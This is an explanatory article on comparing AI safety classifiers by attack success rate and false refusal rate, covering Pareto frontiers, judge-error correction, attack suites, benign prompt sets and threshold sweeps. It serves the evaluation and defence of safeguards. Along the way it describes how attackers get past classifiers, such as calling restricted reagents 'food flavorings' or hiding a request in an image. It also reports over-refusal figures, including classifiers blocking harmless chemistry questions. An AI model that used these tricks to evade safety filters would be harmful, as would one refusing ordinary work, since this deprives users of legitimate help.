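# Pareto frontiers for comparing safety classifiers on attack success and false refusal rates

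## Safety classifiers, their two errors, and the Pareto frontier

A safety classifier is a model that screens the traffic of another AI model. It scores a user's request, the model's response, or the whole exchange for harmfulness, and blocks the text when the score is high enough. Companies that sell access to large language models run these classifiers because people keep finding ways around the refusals that the models learn in training. Classifiers make two kinds of error: they let some attacks through, and they block some harmless requests. Tuning a classifier to make fewer errors of one kind generally produces more of the other, so a ranking on one error alone means little. The Pareto frontier is a way to compare classifiers on both. It includes a result unless another result is better on one error and at least as good on the other. The choice among the results on the frontier depends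 on how much harm each kind of error does.

### From a score to a block

Some of the best-documented safety classifiers come from the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained theirs from a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. One classifier scores the user's prompt. Another scores the model's answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) as the model produces it, and stops the answer once the score passes a set limit, called the *threshold*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that scores the answer together with the prompt.

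This example uses invented scores between 0 and 1 for a system with separate prompt and answer classifiers. A student asks why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. The question is harmless, and a good answer might prevent an accident, but the prompt classifier gives it 0.4 because it concerns toxic gas. An attacker asks for help with a restricted chemical but calls the reagents "food flavorings", which lowers the prompt's score to 0.3. Red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) used this trick successfully against Anthropic's earlier classifiers.

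With the threshold at 0.5, both prompts pass, and the student gets an answer. The attacker's prompt reaches the model, which may refuse or comply. If it complies, a classifier that sees only the answer may also give it a low score, because the answer refers to flavorings. The attack succeeds if the system returns a harmful answer. With the threshold at 0.25, the classifier blocks both prompts, so the attack fails and the student gets a false refusal. At 0.35, it blocks the student's question and passes the attacker's prompt, so it gets both wrong. No threshold gets both right, because the harmless question has the higher score. Across thousands of prompts, the scores of attacks and harmless requests overlap in much the same way, and this overlap causes the trade-off.

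Harmless chemistry questions are hard to classify correctly. Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26.05% of those in the much more technical GPQA.

Operators sometimes accept false refusals on purpose. Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 to block some requests that it knew were probably benign (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It calls this a "safety margin", and made it wider than at any earlier launch so that fewer harmful requests would get through.

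### The two rates

The *attack success rate* (ASR) measures the first error:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{attack goals for which the system gives a harmful answer}}{\text{attack goals tested}}$$

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack success rate (ASR) as the fraction of attacks judged successful. A person or program, called the *judge*, decides whether each answer counts as harmful. A more lenient judge changes the ASR, and so does giving the attacker ten attempts instead of one.

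The *false refusal rate* (FRR) measures the second error:

$$\text{FRR} = \frac{\text{benign requests that get a refusal}}{\text{benign requests tested}}$$

Lowering the threshold makes the classifier stricter. It can only add to what the classifier blocks, since any text that scores at least 0.5 also scores at least 0.35. On a fixed set of prompts and answers, the ASR therefore falls or stays the same, and the FRR rises or stays the same. A threshold of 0 blocks everything, which gives an ASR of 0% and an FRR of 100%. A threshold above every score blocks nothing, so both rates are the same as for the model without a classifier. Sharma and colleagues ran their first prototype at a strict setting, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

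Textbooks on classification use two similar quantities. The *miss rate*, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful texts that the classifier passes. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless texts that it blocks. Both describe the classifier alone, whereas ASR and FRR describe the classifier together with the model behind it. An attack that gets past the classifier must still draw a harmful answer from the model. With one attempt per attack,

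$$\text{ASR} = \text{miss rate} \times \text{share of missed attacks that draw a harmful answer}$$

Suppose the classifier misses 20 attacks out of 100. The model refuses 12 of the 20 and gives useless answers to another 3. The remaining 5 succeed, so the ASR is 5% even though the miss rate is 20%.

The gap can be much wider than that. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their red teamers' prompts with no classifier (a miss rate of 100%), the ASR was only about 14%. Even a version of the model without safety training reached only about 16%, probably because the red teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the safeguards. An input classifier lowered the ASR to 2%, and adding an output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. The researchers also used a different set of attacks, filtered to keep only prompts that worked on a model without safety training. On that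 set, the system with no classifiers had an ASR of 86%. An ASR of 14% could therefore come from a good classifier or from no classifier, depending on the attacks.

The false refusal rate has the same complication. On 1,000 chemistry-related conversations, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. The FRR is therefore 7.0% if the model's own refusals count and 3.4% if they do not, so anyone publishing an FRR needs to say which they used. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) argue in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that a protected system's refusals come from both the classifier and the model, and that a total can attribute the model's refusals to the classifier. Comparing two classifiers that protect different models therefore does not isolate the difference between the classifiers.

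### Dominated points and the frontier

A classifier at a given threshold has one FRR and one ASR, and this pair is its *operating point*. On a chart with FRR along the bottom and ASR up the side, points nearer the lower left corner are better. As the threshold changes, the operating point traces the classifier's *trade-off curve*.

An operating point is *dominated* when another point is no worse on both rates and better on at least one. Suppose a test gives three points:

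- P, with an ASR of 4% and an FRR of 2%
- Q, with an ASR of 6% and an FRR of 1%
- R, with an ASR of 5% and an FRR of 3%

P dominates R, so switching from R to P would let fewer attacks succeed and refuse fewer benign requests. Neither P nor Q dominates the other. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of points that no other measured point dominates, here P and Q. R is excluded because P dominates it, even though Q does not, since Q has a higher ASR than R. Compared with Q, P stops two more attacks in every hundred but refuses one more benign request in every hundred. Which of the two is better depends on how much harm successful attacks and mistaken refusals cause.

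In a real case of about this size, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems on their refusal rate in production traffic and on the number of serious vulnerabilities that red teamers found per thousand queries. The second measure differs from attack success rate, but lower is still better and dominance works the same way.

| System | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusal rate | Dominated by |
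|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.01871 | 0.073% | all three others |
| Exchange classifier | 0.00885 | 0.038% | two-stage cascade |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.00878 | 0.036% | none |
| Production grade | 0.00505 | 0.050% | none |

Cunningham and colleagues say the production-grade system has the best trade-off, but they also count computation, and it uses far less. On the two error measures alone, it shares the frontier with the cascade, which has a lower refusal rate. The exchange classifier falls off the frontier, but that result is uncertain. Red teamers found 2 vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against it and 5 in 569,000 against the cascade. One more discovery against the cascade would have raised its rate to about 0.0105 per thousand queries, and the cascade would then have dominated only the last-generation system.

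A configuration can be on the frontier and still perform poorly, because it is compared only with the others in the same test. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tests guards for models that read both images and text. For one of these models, only 4 of 16 configurations are on the frontier. Their attack success rates range from 43% to 89%, and none of the four combines a low ASR with a low false refusal rate.

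The frontier can also change with the test set. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports results for Meta's classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B. The study used only the classifier's safe-or-unsafe verdict, which gave it a single operating point. On a curated set of violations, it caught 85% and wrongly blocked 9% of acceptable cases, a competitive result. On AgentDojo, where the attacks are instructions planted in the material a tool-using AI agent works with, it caught 54% and wrongly blocked 10% of acceptable cases, and other classifiers dominated it.

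Changing the threshold only moves a classifier along its own curve. To shift the curve, a developer has to change the classifier, as Sharma and colleagues did after their prototype. The improved system had a lower ASR on the replayed prompts and refused about 1.74% of traffic instead of 44%, so it dominated the prototype. They note that the red teamers had attacked only the prototype, so this comparison may overstate the new system's advantage in ASR.

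### Why one score will not do

Two numbers are less convenient than one, and many studies condense them. *Accuracy* is the share of all texts, harmful and harmless, that the classifier sorts correctly. *F1* combines *precision*, the share of blocked texts that really are harmful, with *recall*, the share of harmful texts that the classifier blocks (one minus the miss rate). It is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either one is low:

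$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here TP is the number of harmful texts blocked, FP the number of harmless texts blocked, and FN the number of harmful texts missed.

Both scores depend on the mix of safe and unsafe texts in the test. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 classifiers on a set in which 57% of the prompts were unsafe. PolyGuard-8B had the highest F1 on prompts, 91.17%. It missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and blocked 9.11% of safe ones. Real traffic has a far lower *base rate*, the share of requests that are attacks. If one request in a hundred were an attack and PolyGuard-8B kept the same two error rates, its precision would be about 9% and its F1 about 17%. At one in a thousand, its F1 would be about 2%.

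When attacks are rare, accuracy can favor a classifier that never blocks anything. At one attack per thousand requests, such a classifier would be correct on 99.9% of requests, compared with about 90.9% for PolyGuard-8B.

Even at the right base rate, a single score assigns a fixed weight to each error. F1 counts one missed attack the same as one blocked harmless request. Suppose 100 of a million requests are attacks, and a stricter threshold cuts the miss rate from 10% to 5% but raises the false positive rate from 0.5% to 1%. The change stops 5 more attacks and blocks about 5,000 more harmless requests. F1 drops from about 3.5% to 1.9%, but the change is still worthwhile if one more attack getting through would do more damage than a thousand needless refusals. That is surely not true of spam, but many people would accept the refusals to prevent help with a biological weapon.

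Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model, because misuse could be catastrophic. About two months later, Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut these diversions by about 85%. The announcement says the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful content, but it gives no attack success rates from before and after the change. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether the new classifier dominates the old one or is more lenient and lets more attacks through.

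### The order of work

A comparison starts with measuring both rates for every classifier on the same attacks and benign requests, with the same model behind each classifier and the same judge. The next step is to plot the operating points, or the whole curve for any classifier that gives scores, and discard the dominated points.

Discarding a classifier is provisional until someone has checked the sampling error, which is how far the measured rates could have moved by chance. Sampling error matters even in tests that look large. Anthropic's 2025 post announcing the method, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase amounts to 19 conversations and was not statistically significant.

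Choosing a threshold comes last because it depends on the *refusal budget*, the highest false refusal rate the operator will accept, which no test can determine. Sharma and colleagues, for example, first set limits on false positives, then tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within those limits.

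## Measuring attack success and false refusals so that results can be compared

Two operating points belong on the same chart only if the same procedure produced both, because a difference in procedure can easily change the rates more than the difference between a good classifier and a mediocre one. Published rates seldom meet this condition. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and leave its computation out of the code they release, so a reader may be unable to tell whether two rates are comparable.

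### Attempts per goal

An attack goal usually counts as reached if any attempt at it succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p$ at 1%, this gives 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten and 98% for 392.

A paper on attack methods reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for an older one, against the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the paper's own method used 392 answers per goal, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while the older method used only one. The two figures are therefore weak evidence about which method is better. The same researchers put unmodified harmful questions to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83% of the questions, the judge counted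 at least one answer as a successful attack. The best of 17 published attack methods had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on one model, an attack method led another by 32 percentage points under its original settings but trailed by 50 points when both were limited to five answers per goal. The second comparison also changed how the method searched, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole swing.

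The number of attempts per goal can also change which classifier has the lower ASR. Suppose that behind classifier X every attempt at every goal has a 1% chance of success, while behind classifier Y 5% of the goals succeed every time and the rest never do. With one attempt per goal, X has the lower ASR, 1% against 5%. From the sixth attempt onward Y has the lower one, and after 392 attempts the ASR is 98% for X and still 5% for Y. Converting a one-attempt rate into a many-attempt rate therefore requires knowing how the chance of success varies between goals. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiments, increasing the randomness of sampling left the average one-attempt rate near 20% over most settings but raised the rate over 49 attempts, because it gave more goals a small chance of success.

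The number of attempts should match what an attacker could get in practice. An attacker may be able to try hundreds of times on an anonymous chat service, but fewer on one that suspends accounts after a few blocked requests. If the right number is unknown, it helps to report the ASR at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Repeated attempts at the same goal form a cluster, so they do not count as separate samples.

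### Several attacks on each goal

Testers normally use more than one attack method and can combine the results in different ways. Suppose they try three attacks on ten goals. The first attack succeeds on goals 1, 2 and 3, the second on goals 3 and 4, and the third only on goal 5.

| How the testers combine the results | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the attacks | 6 successes in 30 trials | 20% |
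| Best single attack, used on every goal | 3 goals of 10 | 30% |
| Best attack for each goal | 5 goals of 10 | 50% |

The bottom row is the *best-of-suite* rate. For a set of goals $B$ and a suite of attacks $A$, let $s_a(b)$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on goal $b$ and 0 if it fails. Then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{suite}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\ \max_{a \in A}\ s_a(b)$$

This rate measures how often an attacker succeeds when they can try every attack in the suite, which is usually the case an operator worries about. The average is the success rate of an attacker who tries only one attack, picked at random.

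The best-of-suite rate can be much higher than the average. In *Blind, Not Weak*, a suite of eleven attacks reached 66% of the goals on one model and 82% on another, even behind the best single guard for each. The averages over the same attacks were 17% to 20%. Across the study, the best-of-suite rate was 3.9 to 4.7 times the average. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. A change to one defense's settings lowered the average from 23.5% to 22.0% but raised the best-of-suite rate from 81% to 83%. That rise amounts to two goals in a hundred and could be chance, but a defense can block more attacks overall without protecting more goals.

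Adding attacks to a suite can only raise the best-of-suite attack success rate or leave it unchanged. A classifier with a 40% rate on four attacks may therefore be worse than one with a 60% rate on eleven, so a fair comparison requires running the same suite against both.

The goals also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a well-known evaluation and found some that no reasonable policy would forbid, such as a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. They judged that answering the ten prompts on political activities would clearly violate the policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. Including harmless prompts in the attack set favors stricter classifiers, because a classifier that passes one gets a worse ASR, even though blocking it would have been a false refusal.

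### Correcting for the judge

A large test produces more answers than people can read, so a language model usually judges them. Nguyen and colleagues applied three judges to one attack method, on 150 combinations of goal and model. A judge that only looks for stock refusal phrases counted 144 successes (96.0%), a trained classifier counted 94 (62.7%), and a language model following a written rubric counted 4 (2.7%). Many of the answers contained neither a refusal nor any help. On one model, 31 of 50 only restated the request. For another attack method, the order of the last two judges was reversed, with the trained classifier counting no successes and the rubric judge counting 56.

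If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra gives the size of the bias. Let $\alpha$ be the true ASR, the share of goals for which a careful expert would call the answer harmful. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it marks as harmful. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmful. Both describe the judge here, not the safety classifier. With one answer per goal, a share $\alpha$ of the answers are harmful, and the judge marks a fraction TPR of them. The remaining $1-\alpha$ are harmless, and it marks a fraction FPR of those anyway. On average, then,

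$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

Solving for $\alpha$ gives a correction for the observed rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and recommends estimating the judge's error rates from answers that people have labeled. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes the judge does better than guessing, meaning its TPR is higher than its FPR.

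Suppose a judge reports 10 successes on 500 goals, an ASR of 2%, and has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01. Then

$$\alpha = \frac{0.02-0.01}{0.9-0.01} \approx 0.011$$

The corrected ASR is about 1.1%, which means that about half of the reported successes were probably false alarms.

This estimate is fragile. If the FPR of 0.01 came from 2 errors on 200 harmless answers, a third error would have raised it to 0.015 and cut the corrected ASR to 0.6%. A fourth would have cut the corrected ASR to zero, and a fifth would have made it negative, which is impossible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles both problems in a study of peer reviews. It sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate falls below the judge's FPR of 3.2%. It also redraws the judge's error rates at random in each of 10,000 simulations, so that uncertainty about the judge widens the confidence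 interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together, because it divides by the small difference between them.

The judge's false alarms matter most when the classifiers are good. At true ASRs of 0.1% and 0.5%, the judge in the example would report about 1.1% and 1.4% on average, so a fivefold difference would look like a difference of about a third. At rates this low, it is best for a person to read every answer that the judge marked as harmful. Reading ten such answers is little work, and it removes the judge's false alarms from the count. Finding the harmful answers that the judge missed requires reading a sample of the answers it passed. A report of no failures is not reassuring by itself. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge screening the conversations of transaction agents caught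 only about a fifth of known failure patterns. On one batch it reported no failures, and no correction can recover the true rate from a reported rate of zero.

#### One judge, different errors

A judge can have the same overall accuracy on two equally safe systems and still make one look safer than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true ASR of 0.5 and the judge labels about 80% of each system's answers correctly, but the measured ASR is 0.60 for one system and 0.46 for the other. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the system that looks worse, and a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the other.

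Correcting each rate with the judge's error rates on that system brings both back to 0.50. Correcting both with the averages across systems, 0.83 and 0.23, gives 0.62 and 0.38, which widens the measured gap even though the true rates are equal. Anyone who calibrates a judge once and reuses the result assumes that its error rates are the same on every system.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives good reason to doubt that assumption. It compares four judges with 6,642 human labels and reports that their accuracy varies with the attack, the model and the topic, and is often close to chance. These were hard cases, since people labeled only answers that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful. The accuracy figures therefore do not apply to a whole test, and the labels cannot show how many harmful answers that judge missed. The researchers correct an ASR by multiplying it by the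 judge's precision, which removes the false alarms but does not add the harmful answers the judge missed.

A safety classifier may change how well the judge performs. An output classifier tends to remove the plainly harmful answers, so the remaining answers are probably vaguer and harder to judge than the unprotected model's. The human-labeled sample should therefore include answers from every system in the comparison.

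Automatic judges can also label fewer answers harmful than a person would. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) had a person label 618 answers without seeing the automatic graders' verdicts. For most of these answers, the main grader had given an unclear verdict or none. The person labeled 494 of the 618 harmful, compared with 402 under the automatic labels.

#### Many answers, many chances of a false alarm

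The correction also has to use the judge's error rates for whatever unit the ASR counts. If a goal counts as reached when the judge marks any one of $K$ answers as harmful, the relevant FPR is the chance that it wrongly marks at least one of $K$ harmless answers. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, that chance is 63% for 100 answers, so a system that never gave a harmful answer would appear to have an ASR of 63%.

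Real judges' errors are probably not independent, but the problem still occurs in practice. Nguyen and colleagues asked a model each of 50 unmodified harmful requests 100 times. The ASR was 100% according to the judge that looks for refusal phrases and 50% according to the rubric judge. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Anyone validating a judge for such a test needs to check its verdict on each goal as a whole, including the step that picks one answer from many.

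### When the judge gives no verdict

A judge that is a safety-trained model sometimes refuses to judge. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, this happened on 240 of 8,003 answers. Software that expects a yes or no may silently record such an *abstention* as "not harmful", which is likely to be wrong because a judge is most likely to abstain when an answer is harmful. A second judge from another developer rated all 240 answers and classified 167 as harmful.

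Counting the abstentions as failed attacks would have lowered the ASR by 7 to 9 points for most of the safeguards in the study. It would also have distorted the comparison between them by making the strongest classifier seem to prevent less than it did. The unprotected model's ASR would have fallen from 74% to 66%, while the ASR behind that classifier would have stayed at 3%, because the classifier blocked nearly everything before it reached the judge.

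Abstentions therefore need their own label. A second judge or a person can then resolve them, and evaluators can report the range from counting them all as failures to counting them all as successes. For the unprotected model, that range was 66% to 75%.

Judges can also be inconsistent. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same judge the same text twice, at the setting meant to remove randomness, its verdict on harmfulness changed in 4.7% of cases. Two classifiers that let through the same answer could therefore get different scores for it. To avoid this, they took the majority of five verdicts on each distinct answer and reused that result wherever the answer appeared.

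### Stored attacks and fresh attacks

The easiest way to hold the attacks constant is to store a set and replay it against every classifier, but the result can depend on how the set was collected. Suppose testers attack classifier A until they have 100 prompts that get past it. A misses all 100 by construction, while classifier B, which nobody has attacked yet, makes somewhat different mistakes and blocks 60 of them. B looks far better, but if the testers had started with B, A might have looked better.

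Researchers met this problem earlier in tests of language understanding. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that anyone can build a test on which a given model scores zero, as long as the model makes any errors, so the absolute score means little. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 models to filter out easy questions. They found that the ranking of the tested models could depend heavily on which model did the filtering. In smaller experiments with questions that people had written to fool a particular model, that model scored disproportionately badly.

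Even without such bias, a stored set represents only the kinds of attack it contains. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the same safeguards with two families of automated attack. The table shows three of the safeguards: a classifier that screens prompts and answers, a wrapper that sends several altered copies of each prompt to the model and takes a vote, and an added instruction that encourages refusals. The false refusal rates come from 100 benign prompts and include refusals by the model itself.

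| Safeguard | ASR, attack family 1 | ASR, attack family 2 | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Classifier | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Voting wrapper | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Added instruction | 75% | 7% | 39% |

Against family 1, the classifier has a far lower ASR than any other defense. Against family 2, the voting wrapper nominally dominates it, with a lower FRR and 56 successful attacks in 300 attempts to the classifier's 58. A difference of two successes is far too small to be meaningful, but the classifier no longer has a large advantage. Family 2 had about a thirtieth of the search budget, which could explain why the other defenses' ASRs fell but not why the classifier's rose.

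Fresh red-teaming of each classifier lets attackers adapt to it, as real attackers would. Cunningham and colleagues did this for each of their systems. They counted a serious vulnerability when an attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions that were at least half as detailed, by score, as those of a model without safeguards. They reported vulnerabilities per query because the last-generation system received 695,000 queries and the exchange classifier only 226,000.

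That division assumes that a query represents the same amount of effort and skill against each system. The researchers also report how many hours red teamers said their attacks took. Four attacks against the older system worked on all eight questions and took 27 hours each on average. The only attack that did so against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

Collecting fresh attacks takes a lot of time. The paper describes more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, which found only a handful of vulnerabilities per system. Fresh attacks also make it harder to hold other conditions constant. The older system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4, although the researchers argue that the classifier largely determines how well such a system resists attack. For the two-stage cascade, they also changed the target questions and the reward structure for red teamers.

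A compromise that takes less work is to attack every classifier with the same budget, pool the successful prompts and replay the pool against all of them. Labeling each prompt with the classifier it came from makes it possible to check whether attacks do better on the classifier they were made for. When Alotaibi and Ahmed did something similar with 800 prompts, this advantage averaged only 2.2 points, excluding the strong classifier. But most of the remaining safeguards barely affected the attacks, so an attacker had little to adapt to. The advantage could well be larger between effective classifiers.

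Replayed prompts can also end up in a classifier's training data. A classifier trained on a public attack set may score well on that set because it memorized the prompts, and only testing it on new attacks can show whether it did.

### Choosing the benign requests

The false refusal rate depends just as much on the prompts. It measures something different on ordinary traffic, on deliberately hard benign prompts and on topic-matched benign prompts.

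Testing a classifier on ordinary traffic shows roughly how often users will get a false refusal. Modern classifiers block so little of this traffic that the sample has to be large. At an FRR of 0.05%, a test with 5,000 prompts would produce an average of 2.5 false refusals. Ordinary traffic also contains some attacks, so counting every blocked request as a false refusal slightly overstates the FRR, unless someone reads the blocked requests and removes the attacks.

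Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the last-generation system and the exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds may refuse more or less than 0.1% of an operator's own traffic, where people ask for different things.

Hard benign prompts, which are deliberately chosen to sound harmful but are not, help estimate how a classifier handles requests near the boundary between harmful and benign. They also produce enough refusals to separate classifiers in a modest sample, but they do not estimate how often users are refused overall. Zhang and colleagues' results imply that the classifier WildGuard blocked about 78% of hard benign prompts and 13% of more ordinary ones, while Llama Guard 3 blocked about 10% and 1%. Quoting 78% as WildGuard's false refusal rate would make it sound unusable, while quoting 13% would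 hide how poorly it works for security researchers, nurses and others whose work involves alarming words.

Pairing each harmful prompt with a benign one on the same topic tests whether a classifier recognizes harm or only the topic. If all the attacks in a test concern chemistry and the benign prompts concern cooking, a classifier that only detects chemistry will do extremely well on both rates. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) paired 417 harmful prompts with benign ones in this way.

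Alotaibi and Ahmed found similar behavior in one safeguard, a *probe*, which is a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity. On a standard scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the probe scored 0.643 at telling harmful prompts from matched benign ones and 0.866 at telling two harmless collections of text apart. They concluded that the probe was largely detecting topic.

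The choice of benign set can change the ranking. In the same study, the voting wrapper refused 20% of the matched prompts, and another probe refused 26%. On prompts from OR-Bench, a collection made to test for over-refusal, the wrapper refused 31% and that probe 25%. The samples were small, so chance could explain the reversal. The benign set had a much clearer effect on the false refusal rate at a fixed threshold. The researchers set that probe's threshold to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, but at that threshold it blocked 26% of the matched benign prompts.

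The measured false refusal rate can also depend on how testers sample the benign prompts. The hard version of OR-Bench is sorted by category, so its first hundred prompts cover only two of its ten categories. *Blind, Not Weak* repeated its benign tests with 30 prompts from each category to correct for this.

For an operator choosing a classifier, the main chart should use the FRR measured on ordinary traffic, and the other sets should have separate charts. Pooling the sets produces an FRR that depends mostly on how many prompts of each kind the testers happened to include.

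### Separating the classifier's blocks from the model's refusals

Testers can easily count a classifier's blocks separately from the model's own refusals, because a classifier that blocks a request normally returns a fixed message in place of an answer. A response that exactly matches this message is a block. Zhang and colleagues recommend an exact match because a search for similar wording would also pick up the model's refusals. Testers need a judge to find the model's refusals among the remaining responses.

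They applied the method to one text classifier in front of two models, with 100 attack prompts in each test. The classifier's share of all refusals was

- 0% when the harmful request arrived in an image, which the classifier never received;
- 41% to 45% when the classifier read what the attacker had sent, for example with 28 blocks and 34 refusals by the model;
- 99% when the testers gave the classifier the plain request behind the disguised attack, which no deployed classifier would have.

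The last result came from testing the classifier on the plain request instead of the version the attacker sends, an easy mistake because benchmark files often store the two together. The ASR was about 1% in every test with the plain request, but between 25% and 48% with the attacker's text. For a valid comparison, every classifier must be tested on the attacker's text. A similar mistake can also distort the false refusal rate. In *Blind, Not Weak*, one draft of the benign image test left the request in the accompanying text as well as in the image. A text-only classifier blocked 74% of those inputs, but none after the researchers removed the text.

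The classifier's share of refusals does not show how much harm it prevents, because the classifier usually acts before the model and gets credit for blocking requests that the model would have refused anyway. In an extreme case from Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Llama 2, one probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but made almost no difference to which attacks succeeded. Most of the prompts it stopped would have failed without it.

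### Testing the model with no classifier

To measure what a classifier adds, evaluators need to run the same test without it. On the attack side, this *undefended baseline* varies widely between models. Xin and colleagues report that one attack method succeeded on 17% of goals against an undefended Llama 2 7B and on 98% against an undefended Mistral 7B. OpenAI's moderation filter let through 57% of the attacks in the Llama tests and 37% in the Mistral tests. With the filter, the Llama system's attack success rate (ASR) could be at most 17%, since the filter cannot create successes. The Mistral system's ASR must have been between 35% and 37%, since only 2% of the attacks failed without the filter. The Llama system therefore had the lower ASR, even though the filter let through more of the attacks on it.

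The baseline matters just as much for false refusals. Without a safeguard, Alotaibi and Ahmed's main model refused 8% of the matched benign prompts, and Llama 2 refused 50%. On OR-Bench the figures were 16% and 88%. A classifier in front of Llama 2 can add at most 12 points to that 88%, so even a very strict one would seem to add few false refusals. The 26% FRR of the classifier in the table above includes the 8% that the main model refused without it, so the classifier added 18 points.

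A chart should therefore include a point for the undefended model. If that point is near the bottom, the model's ASR is already close to zero, and the test cannot show how many attacks a classifier prevents. A point far to the right means the model already refuses many harmless prompts, so the test cannot measure the false refusals a classifier adds. Two quick runs without a classifier will reveal either problem before the full comparison, and the fix is to use a different model or different prompts.

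The refusal judge also needs checking against human labels, and the correction above works for its errors too. Refusals seem somewhat easier to judge than harm. In *Blind, Not Weak*, agreement between the judge and human labels was 0.79 for refusals and 0.68 for harm, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifier blocks don't need this correction, which is another reason to count them separately.

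### What to record for every prompt

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often cannot repair a faulty comparison afterward unless they logged it in great detail. Where possible, testers should let the classifier score each exchange without blocking it, so that the log holds both the score and the answer the model would have given. For each prompt and each attempt, the log should contain:

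- an identifier for the goal or benign request, the set it came from, and its topic or category;
- for attacks, the method, the attempt number, and the classifier against which someone developed the prompt;
- the exact input that the classifier received and the exact input that the model received;
- the classifier's version, its raw scores for the prompt and the answer, its threshold, and whether it blocked;
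- the model's version, system prompt and sampling settings;
- the full answer, including the answer without a classifier, with empty replies and technical errors marked as such;
- whether a refusal came from the classifier, the model, or a filter run by the model's provider;
- the judge's version and instructions, and every verdict it gave, with abstentions under their own label;
- any human label, and whether the person could see the judge's verdict or the name of the classifier.

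## Plotting the trade-off as the threshold moves

If a log holds every raw score, along with the model's answer when the classifier blocks nothing, testers can work out both error rates at any threshold without rerunning the test. This calculation is called a *threshold sweep*.

### The sweep

For one classifier, the steps are:

1. Run every attack and every benign prompt once, with the classifier scoring but not blocking. For each attack, record the score and whether the judge called the answer harmful. For each benign prompt, record the score and whether the model itself refused.
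2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Start with a threshold above the highest score, then lower it to each distinct score in turn. Any threshold between two neighboring scores blocks the same prompts as the higher of the two, so there is no need to try it.
4. At each threshold, count the attacks that score below it and draw a harmful answer. Then count the benign prompts that score at or above it, plus any others that the model refuses.
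5. Divide the counts by the numbers of attacks and benign prompts, and plot the FRR across and the ASR up.

In pseudocode, a single pass through the sorted scores is enough:

```
successes = number of attacks with a harmful answer
refusals  = number of benign prompts the model refuses
save (infinity, refusals / n_benign, successes / n_attacks)

for t in distinct scores, highest first:
    successes -= attacks scoring exactly t with a harmful answer
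    refusals  += benign prompts scoring exactly t that the model answers
    save (t, refusals / n_benign, successes / n_attacks)
```

The first saved point represents the undefended model, and the last the threshold that blocks everything. `refusals` counts only the classifier's own blocks if it starts at zero and increases by one for each benign prompt that scores exactly `t`.

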